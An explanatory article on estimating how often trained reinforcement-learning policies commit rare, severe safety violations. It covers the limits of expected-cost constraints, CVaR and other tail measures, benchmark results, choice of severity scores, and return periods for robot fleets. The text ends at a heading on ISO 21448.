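# Estimating how often a trained policy will commit rare, severe safety violations

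## Cost, budgets and averages in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and reaches a new state. Its policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures undesirable behaviour such as driving through a hazard or exceeding a speed limit. The aim is a policy that earns a high reward while keeping its cost under some limit.

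In most of the field, that limit applies to an average, and a policy can have a low average cost even if a small share of its runs go badly wrong. How often such runs occur, and how well a limited number of trial runs can reveal that frequency, are separate statistical questions. The frequency can be expressed as a probability per run or as a return period, the average number of runs between one such event and the next. A limit on the average rules out some possibilities, though fewer than one might expect.

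### The constrained problem

An episode is one complete run of a policy, from its start until the environment ends it or a time limit passes. The sum of its rewards is the return, R, and the sum of its nonnegative costs is the episodic cost, C. Many studies use Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes how the suite defines cost. In navigation tasks, a step's cost is the number of violations in progress. In locomotion tasks, it is one if the robot moves faster than a set speed and zero otherwise. The paper's episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so the cost of a locomotion episode can range from 0 to 1,000. The budget, d, is 25 per episode.

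The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a cost function and the budget. The task is to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E denotes the average over everything random in an episode: the starting state, the environment's response and any random choice by the policy. Theory and training algorithms often discount later costs, whereas evaluations usually report the plain sum.

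A common way to solve this problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a nonnegative price per unit of cost:

maximise over policies, and minimise over λ ≥ 0, the quantity E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

In practice, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm is trained on reward minus λ times cost, while λ is updated in parallel. λ rises when the estimated mean cost is above the budget, so that the next round of training puts more weight on avoiding cost, and falls towards zero when the mean is below the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of the expected-cost form largely to the fact that expected cost has the same additive structure as expected reward, so the two combine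 into a single value that existing algorithms can estimate.

The same convenience means that the penalty doesn't depend on how cost is spread across episodes. Suppose λ is 0.5, the budget d is 25, and two policies both have a mean cost of 40. One has a cost of 40 in every episode, and the other has a cost of 400 in every tenth episode and zero in the rest. Both incur a penalty of 0.5 × (40 − 25) = 7.5. The multiplier's update is also the same for both, because it depends only on E[C] − d. Tetteh and Fleming note that, with neural networks, the method doesn't guarantee that even the mean constraint will be met, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against confusing it with a hard safety filter.

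### What evaluations report

After training, researchers run the policy for a number of episodes and average the results. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, follow a standard protocol for policies trained on recorded data. They train three times from different random seeds, run each trained policy for 20 episodes and divide the mean cost by the limit. A method counts as safe on a task if the average is at most 1. Their algorithm estimates danger at each state, but they keep the average criterion so their results can be compared with earlier work, and they state that it does not measure safety at each state. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses six seeds and a budget of 25, and reports the mean and standard deviation of episodic cost across seeds.

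The standard deviation in such tables describes the spread between training runs, though it is easy to misread as the spread between episodes. An average that meets the limit can hide large differences even between runs. For one car-navigation task, Keswani and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs. Because costs cannot be negative, three runs can produce those figures only if one of them has a cost of about 1.9. One of the three trained policies therefore averaged nearly twice the limit on a task that the method passed.

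Formal guarantees often concern expected cost too. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) proves that, under stated assumptions about the environment, every policy its algorithm deploys during learning satisfies the constraint E[C] ≤ d with high probability. That probability refers to whether the algorithm's sampled models come close enough to the true dynamics, not to the share of episodes that stay within budget. The paper builds on the classical expected-cost formulation and leaves safety at individual states to future work.

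### One mean, many distributions

Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

A conventional results table would show little of how erratic this policy is. The standard deviation of its cost from one episode to the next is 30. If several training runs all produced this same policy and each run's figure averaged 20 episodes, the standard deviation between runs would be about 30/√20, or 7. With 100 episodes per run, it would be 3. Averaging more episodes therefore shrinks the error bar and makes the policy look steadier, even though its cost still varies just as much between episodes.

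A policy can meet its limit by balancing rare catastrophic failures against many safe episodes, a problem that *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls "expectation myopia". Training doesn't favour a safer policy with the same average damage and reward, as a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) helps to show. An agent can go left, which earns reward and does damage, or go right, which ends the episode. Suppose each left move earns a fixed reward and does one unit of damage, and the damage budget is 25. One policy goes left exactly 25 times and then right. Another keeps no count and goes left with probability 25/26 at every step. Both do 25 units of damage on average and earn the same expected return, so the constrained objective ranks them equal. However, the first policy never exceeds the budget, while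 the second exceeds it in 36% of episodes and does at least 100 units of damage in 2%.

Summing cost within an episode also discards information about how long violations last and how large each one is. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, show two trajectories with similar total cost, one of which stays in the forbidden zone for eight consecutive steps and the other for no more than three. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small total does not make a policy safe when a single large violation would be catastrophic.

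### Violation probability, quantile and CVaR

Three quantities describe the upper end of the cost distribution more directly.

The violation probability, P(C > ℓ), is the chance that an episode's cost C exceeds a level ℓ. For the policy in the 90/10 example, it is 0.1 when ℓ is set to the budget of 25.

One can also fix the probability and find the cost level, which is called a quantile. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) defines the quantile for a tail fraction ε as the smallest level that cost exceeds with probability at most ε. In finance, this is called value-at-risk. Requiring the quantile to be at most ℓ is the same as requiring P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε. A small change in ε can cause a large change in the quantile. In the 90/10 example, cost exceeds zero with probability exactly 0.1, so the quantile is zero at ε = 0.1 but 100 at ε = 0.09.

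Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, averages over the tail and so avoids the jump. At level 0.1 it is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. (Some papers label the same quantity 0.9, after the fraction left out.) From 100 evaluation episodes, one sorts the costs and averages the ten largest, which in the example gives 100. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the average cost of episodes at or above the quantile, and here the shorthand fails: the quantile is zero, every episode is at or above zero, and the result is merely the mean, 10. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give a formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, that remains valid in such cases:

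CVaR at level α = the minimum over t of t + E[(C − t)₊]/α,

where (C − t)₊ is the amount by which cost exceeds t, or zero if it does not. Since many safe policies have a large share of episodes at exactly zero cost, the distinction matters in practice.

### What a limit on the mean guarantees

Because cost is never negative, a limit on the mean does restrict how often large costs can occur. Take any multiple k of the budget. Episodes costing at least kd contribute at least kd × P(C ≥ kd) to the mean, and all other episodes contribute zero or more. Hence

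kd × P(C ≥ kd) ≤ E[C] ≤ d, and so P(C ≥ kd) ≤ 1/k.

Markov's inequality implies that a policy satisfying the mean constraint can reach four times the cost budget in at most a quarter of its episodes, and ten times the budget in at most a tenth.

The formula above gives an upper bound on CVaR. The minimum over t is at most the value at t = 0, which is E[C]/α for nonnegative cost. At level 0.1, CVaR is therefore at most ten times the mean, since the worst tenth of episodes cannot account for more than the total cost. A budget of 25 on the mean thus caps CVaR at 250.

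Both limits are correct but far too loose to certify that severe episodes are rare. The mean constraint alone guarantees a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 episodes only when k = 1,000, which corresponds to a cost of 25,000, but a locomotion episode of 1,000 steps cannot cost more than 1,000. At that maximum, k is 40 and the bound is 2.5%, so the mean constraint permits a policy to be in violation at every step of one episode in 40. The CVaR ceiling is little more useful for certifying the tail. The mean would have to be 2.5 or less to guarantee, from the mean alone, that the worst tenth of episodes averages no more than 25.

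The table below compares four cost distributions, each with a mean of exactly 25.

| Cost per episode | Episodes over budget | Episodes costing 100 or more | CVaR at level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 0% | 0% | 25 |
| The left-or-right policy that keeps no count | 36% | 2% | 84 |
| 0 in three episodes of four, 100 in the fourth | 25% | 25% | 100 |
| 0 in 39 episodes of 40, 1,000 in the fortieth | 2.5% | 2.5% | 250 |

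The third distribution reaches Markov's limit for k = 4 and the fourth reaches the CVaR ceiling, so neither bound can be improved without further information. The fourth also goes over budget less often than the second or third but has by far the worst tail, which is a reason not to rely on the violation probability at a single level. Where trained policies fall between these extremes has to be measured.

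Knowing how much cost varies between episodes tightens the bound somewhat. Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability of exceeding the mean by at least x to σ²/(σ² + x²), where σ² is the variance of cost between episodes. For the policy in the second row, this lowers the bound on the probability of a cost of 100 or more from 25% to about 10%, while the true probability is 2%. Reporting the standard deviation between episodes, and not just between seeds, would therefore allow a tighter, though still loose, bound.

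### Where the mean is the right quantity

Constraining expected cost is correct when harm adds up linearly. Suppose cost measures wear on a motor. Over 10,000 episodes, the 90/10 policy causes about 100,000 units of wear, and so does a policy that costs 10 every time. Chance variation in the first total is only about 3%, so the owner replaces motors about as often under either policy. For wear or fuel, it is right to treat infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, which is what Eckel and colleagues object to in expected cost. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes much the same distinction: a constraint on the episode's expected total suits energy consumption and resource use, while avoiding accidents and damage calls for a constraint at every step.

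Whether an average is enough can depend on the purpose, even for the same physical quantity. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below what its battery holds until it reaches a charger. Mean energy use is enough to forecast the electricity bill, because the bill is linear in energy. Running out of charge is a threshold event, so it can happen on one trip even when average use over many trips is low.

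When harm is not proportional to cost, a constraint on expected cost can still be useful if the cost is redefined. If an episode has a cost of one when it crosses the dangerous level and zero otherwise, the expected cost is the violation probability. The constrained problem keeps its form, so the objection to averages is really an objection to averaging a number that does not measure the harm. A very small budget on ordinary costs has a similar effect. If each unsafe step has a cost of one, the probability of any unsafe step in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues describe researchers using this bound to approximate constraints on probability. A policy that meets a budget of 0.01 would therefore have no unsafe steps in at least 99% of episodes.

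Both remedies are hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues observe that with a budget close to zero, agents often either fail to improve or exceed the budget. Tangri and Calliess find that the all-or-nothing cost gives a sparse training signal, and that estimates built on it become unstable as the permitted probability shrinks. For an event that happens once in 1,000 episodes, this cost is zero in nearly every episode.

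## How much cost trained policies concentrate in their worst episodes

Most benchmark tables report only mean cost, so measuring how cost varies across episodes requires rerunning the trained policies and recording every episode. Tetteh and Fleming did this for five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, in which a simple robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier to a general-purpose learning method, while CPO and FOCOPS build the limit on expected cost into each policy update. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and had it take its average action instead of sampling one. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR at level 0.1, here the average cost of its ten costliest episodes, is within the budget of 25.

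The table lists their results in order of return. The last column can be calculated from the two before it. If every episode had the same cost, every value in that column would be 10%.

| Algorithm | Task | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at level 0.1 | Share of all cost in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
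| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |

None of the nine rows is tail-safe, and the worst tenth of episodes averages between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cost budget. Eight of the rows also exceed the budget on average, so a table of mean costs would already show that they are unsafe. Only CPO on PointGoal1 is safe on average but unsafe in the tail. Per 100 episodes, its ten worst account for about 1,390 of a total cost of 1,900, or 73%, and the other 90 average less than 6 each.

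### Policies that pass the mean test

Two more such cases come from a second experiment, in which Tetteh and Fleming compared their own method, OQ-SAC, with SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on four navigation and four locomotion tasks. OQ-SAC penalises the predicted upper tail of future cost and steers data collection towards uncertain but promising actions. On the navigation task PointPush1, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204, while SAC-Lagrangian had a mean of 8 and a CVaR of 76. The reported ratio of tail to mean for OQ-SAC is 10.2, slightly above the ceiling of 10 at this level. The excess must come from rounding (a mean of 20.4, for instance, would print as 20), so nearly all of OQ-SAC's cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

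A high ratio of CVaR to mean cost can be harmless. On Hopper, a one-legged running task, OQ-SAC also had a ratio of 10, with a mean of 0.1 and a CVaR of 1.0, but the worst tenth of episodes used only 4% of the budget on average.

All three navigation policies that passed the mean test barely did the task. CPO's return on PointGoal1 was 2.9, against about 25 for the best policies, and the two policies on PointPush1 had returns of about zero. In the table above, the share of cost in the worst tenth of episodes rises almost steadily as return falls. The second experiment shows the same tendency more loosely. A likely reason is that a policy that barely attempts the task seldom enters a hazard, but stays there for a long time when it does. In the paper's plots of cost within episodes, the costliest navigation episodes accumulate violations over much of their length, which fits this explanation.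 The study therefore provides little evidence about useful navigation policies that pass on average but fail in the tail.

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) compared their risk-averse method, ORAC, with an earlier one, WCSAC, on modified versions of two tasks, with 400-step episodes and a cost budget of 10. They trained each method from ten seeds and ran 100 evaluation episodes per seed. On PointButton1, all four risk-averse variants had mean costs between 4.7 and 6.7, within the budget, but the worst quarter of their episodes averaged between 11.4 and 16.5. Their returns of 10 to 14 were not far below the 14.6 of a baseline that constrained mean cost but exceeded the budget on average.

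In a small maze from the same paper, constraining the mean cost led the agent to choose a route with a risky tail. The short route to the goal costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. A guard is present in 15% of episodes, and the agent cannot observe whether there is one. The long route always costs 4 and earns less reward. The short route's mean cost is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, which is within the limit of 5. The mean-constrained agent took the short route in all ten training runs, so its cost was four times the limit in about one episode in seven.

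How often policies meet their mean cost budget but exceed it in their worst episodes depends heavily on the cost function and the test. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) trained 175 policies with seven methods on five tasks. They found that 18 met the budget on average while their CVaR, the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes, exceeded it. They had replaced the tasks' own costs with a small charge for each action plus an occasional spike. They ran only 20 episodes per policy, so each CVaR is the cost of a single episode, the one with the highest cost.

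### Frequency, size and duration

A policy that exceeds its budget less often can still have a worse tail. In a test with a single training seed, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one hazard, OQ-SAC went over budget in 10% of episodes and its CVaR was 41. With two, it went over in only 6%, but its CVaR was 116. Four of the ten worst episodes with two hazards cost at most 25 each, so the six over budget averaged at least about 177. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern. At a budget of 25, its risk-neutral variants went over in more than 30% of episodes on every navigation task except Circle. The variant that went over least often tended to have larger overruns than another variant.

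CVaR at level 0.1 can hide differences in how often rare, bad episodes occur. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in the survival game Craftax and counted violations, such as killing harmless creatures, over about 2,400 episodes per method. Two of the agents had almost the same return and the same average rate of violations. The agent trained with a constraint on the mean committed more than one violation in 1.3% of episodes (roughly 31), while the agent trained to stay within one violation per episode did so in 0.4% (roughly 10). Despite this threefold difference, their CVaRs were 1.14 and 1.04, because CVaR averages over the worst tenth of episodes, and most of those had exactly one violation. A third agent had a CVaR of 2.20, but its average violation rate was also nearly twice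 as high, so the way its violations were spread across episodes doesn't fully explain its worse tail.

In 2024, Eckel and colleagues proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to measure how long violations last. Each episode's longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is divided by the episode's length. A batch's score is the largest of these fractions among its training episodes, and EMCC is the average score over a stretch of training. In their experiments, they kept only the highest-scoring tenth of batches.

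On PointCircle1, where a robot circles within a boundary, EMCC in the last third of training was 0.58 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.21 for SAC-Lagrangian, although TRPO-Lagrangian's cost per step over all of training was about half of SAC-Lagrangian's. Part of the EMCC gap may be an artefact of batch size, because TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch on this task and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the maximum of 20 values tends to be larger than a single value.

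EMCC can also be low for a policy that routinely violates its limit. In one of the authors' two-dimensional test tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to cut straight through the forbidden zone. Its mean cost was 9.4 against a limit of 5, but it had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms late in training because the crossing was short. The authors therefore read EMCC alongside the cost curve. Their EMCC figures describe exploration during training, not a finished policy, though one could compute the longest unsafe run for evaluation episodes in the same way.

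### Why locomotion and navigation differ

Tetteh and Fleming found a very different result on the locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body runs forward under a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every training seed for HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and on four of five for Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d seed had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d but very unsafe on HalfCheetah, with a mean of 308 and a CVaR of 597.

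On some tasks, reducing mean cost can be enough to control the tail, without a tail-aware method. A variant of OQ-SAC that penalised mean predicted cost was tail-safe on both tasks it was tested on, HalfCheetah and Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on these tasks when trained towards a mean cost of 10 or 5 instead of 25, although this was tested with only one seed.

No method was tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming also tried four ways of tightening the constraint, in 38 single-seed runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

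- maximising reward only in states from which a learned model predicts that the agent can stay safe;
- showing the agent how much of its budget is left, and replacing its reward with a penalty once the budget is spent;
- adjusting the Lagrange multiplier according to the tail of recent episode costs instead of their mean;
- predicting the distribution of future cost for each state and action, and penalising its upper tail.

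All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, return fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above roughly 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1.

The paper's explanation is that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all of its HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of its Walker2d episodes, with high returns. On PointGoal2 its safe episodes achieved almost nothing, and on PointButton1 only 7% of its episodes were safe. This describes the difference between the tasks more than it explains it, since a policy with frequent safe episodes is already close to having a safe tail. The paper presents it as an association. It also notes that at least one method controlled the tail on each locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, so any other difference between the two groups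 could be responsible. Most results use only three training seeds. The test with varying numbers of hazards might have separated the possible causes, but it found no setting with a safe tail.

Training length is another possible explanation. Tetteh and Fleming trained for at most one million steps, and studies with longer training have had more success on navigation. After five million steps on the modified PointGoal1, one ORAC variant earned a return of 32.8, compared with 35.1 for the mean-constrained baseline. The worst quarter of its episodes had an average cost of 10.0, right at the budget, though the worst tenth could still have averaged up to 25. Chemingui and colleagues trained for ten million steps on the standard PointGoal1 with a budget of 25. In the last fifth of training, their method, SteinGate, kept about 99% of episodes within budget, with an average return of 9.8 in those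 episodes. EVO, which models the tail of the cost distribution during training, was equally safe but earned 3.7. Those percentages don't show how costly the remaining 1% of episodes were, so they don't establish tail safety in Tetteh and Fleming's sense, but they make it hard to argue that navigation tails can't be controlled.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) reports zero cost on four navigation tasks after five to ten million steps, including PointGoal1 with a return of 13.6. But each figure averages only ten episodes, and a policy that violates the constraint in 10% of episodes would show no violations in ten episodes about a third of the time.

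CPO's results on PointGoal1 depend heavily on the training set-up. In Tetteh and Fleming's runs, it had a mean cost of 19 and a return of 2.9. In Chemingui and colleagues' runs, it stayed within budget in only 26% of episodes and had a return of 19.2 in those episodes. Eckel and colleagues, who also trained for ten million steps, ended with a mean cost of 43 and a return just below zero. CPO's row in the first table, the only one that passes on average but fails in the tail, therefore describes particular trained policies rather than a stable property of the algorithm.

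### What an average of ten episodes leaves out

Each of Tetteh and Fleming's tail figures is an average over the worst ten of 100 episodes, and the estimates vary widely between training runs. OQ-SAC's CVaR on PointPush1, for example, is 204 with a standard deviation of 139. They reset the environment with the same 100 random seeds for every policy, which makes comparisons fairer but means that training more policies does not test them on new layouts. The policies always took their average action, so the results exclude any accidents that random action choices would have caused.

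CVaR at level 0.1 averages cost over the worst tenth of episodes, so even a perfectly accurate value can hide much rarer violations. Suppose a locomotion policy breaks the speed limit at all 1,000 steps of one episode in 10,000 and has zero cost in the rest. Its true mean cost is 0.1 and its true CVaR is 1.0, the same as the harmless-looking figures for Hopper. An evaluation of 100 episodes would miss the event 99% of the time, and both estimates would then be zero.

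## Defining a catastrophic violation and an acceptable rate

Before running the first episode, an evaluator looking for a failure that happens once in thousands of episodes has to decide what counts as that failure, how to score near misses, and how often the failure may happen. Someone who has already seen the results can set the threshold for a catastrophe just above the worst of them, and any policy will then appear free of catastrophes. In the forerunner of the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448, ISO (2019) similarly advises developers to specify before a test drive when the test stops, how it is divided between real and simulated driving, and which unintended behaviours count.

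### The event

Suppose a task counts the steps in which a robot touches something it should avoid, and the limit is 25 per episode. In one episode, the robot leans against an obstacle for 30 consecutive steps. In another, it brushes past obstacles 30 times, for one step each. In a third, it runs into a person at full speed and bounces off after one step. The counts are 30, 30 and 1, so only the third episode is within the limit, even though it is the only one in which someone gets hurt.

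All-or-nothing costs like this are common. *CRAX* (2026), a suite of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, uses a binary cost for breaking a speed limit, leaving the permitted area, touching the ground with a restricted limb and colliding with a solid obstacle. The cost grows with the size of the violation only when the agent rises above a height limit or, in some tasks, moves deeper into a hazard region.

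Which event to count depends on how the harm arises. For the electric car that must reach a charger, it is a budget overrun. When a single blow does the damage, the event is one severe step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the expected cost of each step separately, so a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another. If the danger is prolonged exposure, such as a motor overheating, a better choice is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which Eckel and colleagues measured during training.

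Even for budget overruns, the evaluator has to choose between measuring frequency and size, which can diverge, as they did in the navigation tests. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method A-Lag went over budget half as often as Safe AD on the running task Ant, but by twice as much each time, so their average excess cost was the same. An evaluator who counts every overrun could therefore rank the two policies differently from one who counts only large overruns.

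The definition should also leave little room for disagreement about whether a violation occurred. In an ISO example for automatic emergency braking, a system that brakes when it detects an imminent collision, the hazardous event is braking for longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it. Reviewers can check the duration from a log, but they have to judge whether an attentive driver would have seen a need to brake, and two reviewers of the same recording may disagree.

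### The severity score

A catastrophic violation may not occur at all during the evaluation. If evaluators record only whether each episode contained a catastrophe, 1,000 episodes without one produce 1,000 identical entries, even if the policy narrowly avoided catastrophe in a hundred of them. A severity score measures how close each episode came to catastrophe, or how far past that point it went. A catastrophic violation is then a score above a fixed threshold, and the scores of near misses can help estimate how often such violations occur.

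For that to work, the score has to vary continuously among near misses, because tail methods estimate how quickly episodes become rarer as severity rises. A score that takes only a few values gives them little information about this. The score must also be higher for episodes closer to the real catastrophe. The table compares five candidate scores, each signed so that a higher value is worse.

| Score for an episode | Episodes without contact | Episodes with contact | Main weakness |
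|---|---|---|---|
| Summed cost, one unit per step in contact | Always zero | Counts steps, up to the length of the episode | A long graze outranks a short, hard impact |
| Worst single-step cost | Zero, unless cost starts before contact | Varies only if cost grows with the violation | With binary cost, it is just "yes" or "no" |
| Smallest distance to a hazard, negated | Varies continuously | Stops at zero, unless it includes depth of penetration | Ignores speed |
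| Smallest time to collision, negated | Varies while the gap is closing | Stops at zero | Ignores how hard the impact would be |
| Peak contact force | Always zero | Varies continuously | Shows nothing about near misses that avoid contact |

Peak contact force is a poor score if any contact is a catastrophe, but it works well for a robot arm that touches objects all day and must never crush one, because the arm's light contacts count as near misses.

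Time to collision is the distance between two road users divided by their closing speed. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed such measures for traffic and found none that suits every situation. The simple version assumes that both vehicles move along one line, so it can be undefined or biased when paths cross. A two-dimensional version predicts the positions and outlines of both vehicles and finds the earliest moment at which they overlap. According to research cited in the review, the two versions can differ by roughly 20% even below 1.5 seconds, a common threshold for a serious conflict. Another measure, post-encroachment time, is the interval between one road user leaving a conflict area and the other entering it. It can be used in an evaluation but not for a warning, because its value is known only after the encounter.

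A plausible score can still rank episodes in the wrong order. Suppose the catastrophe is a warehouse robot hitting a person hard, and the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared. In one episode it approaches a shelf at 0.2 metres per second and turns away at a distance of 3 centimetres. In another it approaches a person at 2 metres per second and swerves at 40 centimetres. Braking could have stopped the robot before it reached the shelf but not before it reached the person, yet smallest distance and time to collision (0.15 seconds against 0.2) both rank the shelf as the closer call. If the robot works among shelves all day, such manoeuvres will fill the top of the ranking, and a model fitted to the "worst" episodes will mostly describe slow manoeuvres near shelves.

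Dividing the available distance by the stopping distance corrects the order. Salah and colleagues list this ratio as the proportion of stopping distance, with values above 1 meaning that braking alone would be enough. The robot has 3 centimetres before the shelf and needs 1 to stop, so the ratio is 3. It has 40 centimetres before the person and needs a metre, so the ratio is 0.4. Measuring only the distance to people would remove the shelves from the ranking, but it would treat slow and fast approaches alike.

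There is no accepted method for choosing a score. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, surveyed ways of shortening road tests and found no criteria in the literature for selecting the best proximity measure, although crash predictions from near misses depend heavily on which measure is used. They also note that a measure built from a system's internal signals requires access to those signals, whereas an observable one, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian, works for any system.

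### What the rate refers to

A rate needs a unit of exposure: a step, an episode, an hour or a kilometre. Steps are usually a bad choice because violations cluster in consecutive steps. Suppose a policy completes 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and violations occur only in 400 consecutive steps of one episode. The rate is 0.0004 per step. If steps were independent, that rate would imply a violation in about a third of episodes, but only one episode in 1,000 had any.

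Episodes are closer to independent, but an episode doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of operation outside the test. If an episode lasts 100 seconds, one event in 20,000 episodes is one in about 556 hours. If the environment ends an episode at the first collision, or a faster policy finishes early, the same rate per episode corresponds to a different rate per hour. The choice between hours and kilometres can also change a comparison. If two delivery robots each have one collision per 1,000 hours, but one averages 4 kilometres an hour and the other 8, the slower robot has twice as many collisions per kilometre. For a fixed amount of delivery work, the rate per kilometre is the better guide.

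Every rate is also an average over starting conditions. Imagine a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes in fog and once in 100,000 otherwise. If 5% of episodes are foggy, it fails about once in 16,800 episodes. If 20% are foggy, it fails about once in 4,800, and a test without fog would give a rate of one in 100,000. ISO's example test plan for emergency braking sets such shares explicitly: half the data by day, 35% at night and 15% at dusk, with 5% in fog and 5% in snow. ISO also allows developers to choose conditions in which the accident of interest is more likely. This helps to find failures, but the resulting rate applies to the harder conditions and needs reweighting to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

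How often some conditions occur depends partly on the policy. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ice falling from a truck. An automated car's route planning affects how often it follows trucks, so a preference for motorways changes its exposure to this hazard. A fixed set of starting positions can represent the environment, but the evaluator should let the policy create the rest of the situation, as it would in use.

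The last choice is whether the policy samples its actions or always takes the average one, since the two can fail at different rates. If sampling produces a disastrous action once in 10 million steps, about one in 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps will fail, and a test with average actions would never show it. Removing the randomness can also add failures, for instance if the policy relied on it to get out of a corner. The evaluation should use whichever version will be deployed.

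### Return periods and fleets

If the probability of a catastrophic violation is p per episode, the return period is T = 1/p, the average number of episodes between events. It is easy to misread this as a safe interval. In one episode, the probability of no event is 1 − 1/T. In N independent episodes it is (1 − 1/T)^N, so

P(at least one event in N episodes) = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N.

When N equals T and T is large, the second term is close to 1/e, or 37%, so the probability of at least one event is about 63%. With a return period of 20,000 episodes, the chance is almost 10% after 2,000 episodes and reaches 95% after 60,000. A policy with this return period completes 20,000 episodes without an event more than a third of the time, so a test of that length with no events is weak evidence that the target has been met.

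A violation rate that sounds low for one robot can mean frequent violations across a fleet. Suppose 500 robots each complete 20 episodes a day, and one in 20,000 episodes has a violation. Each robot has a violation every 1,000 days on average, but the fleet averages one every two days, or five in ten days. If episodes are independent, the fleet has between one and nine violations in 96% of ten-day periods, and none in fewer than 1%. If a fault or weather condition affected all the robots together, the average would still be five, but the violations would cluster, so more periods would have few or none and some would have many more than five.

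The evaluator can also work backwards from an acceptable risk for the whole fleet. Keeping the chance of any event in those 100,000 episodes to 10% would require a return period of about 950,000 episodes, nearly ten times the number the fleet will run.

A single acceptable rate is seldom enough when violations vary in severity. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing automated driving, suggests a separate upper bound on the crash rate for each severity class, which can be expressed as an average distance between crashes. If severity is a continuous score, the evaluator can similarly assign a return period to each of several severity levels and later compare those levels with the return levels from a fitted tail.

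Targets in transport are far stricter than one in 20,000. Putze and colleagues note that civil aviation requires catastrophic failure conditions to occur less than once in a billion hours. The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, give an indicative limit of one fatality per 10 million hours of operation. At 100 seconds per episode, the EU limit would be one fatality per 360 million episodes.

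### How ISO 21448 sets a rate for emergency braking

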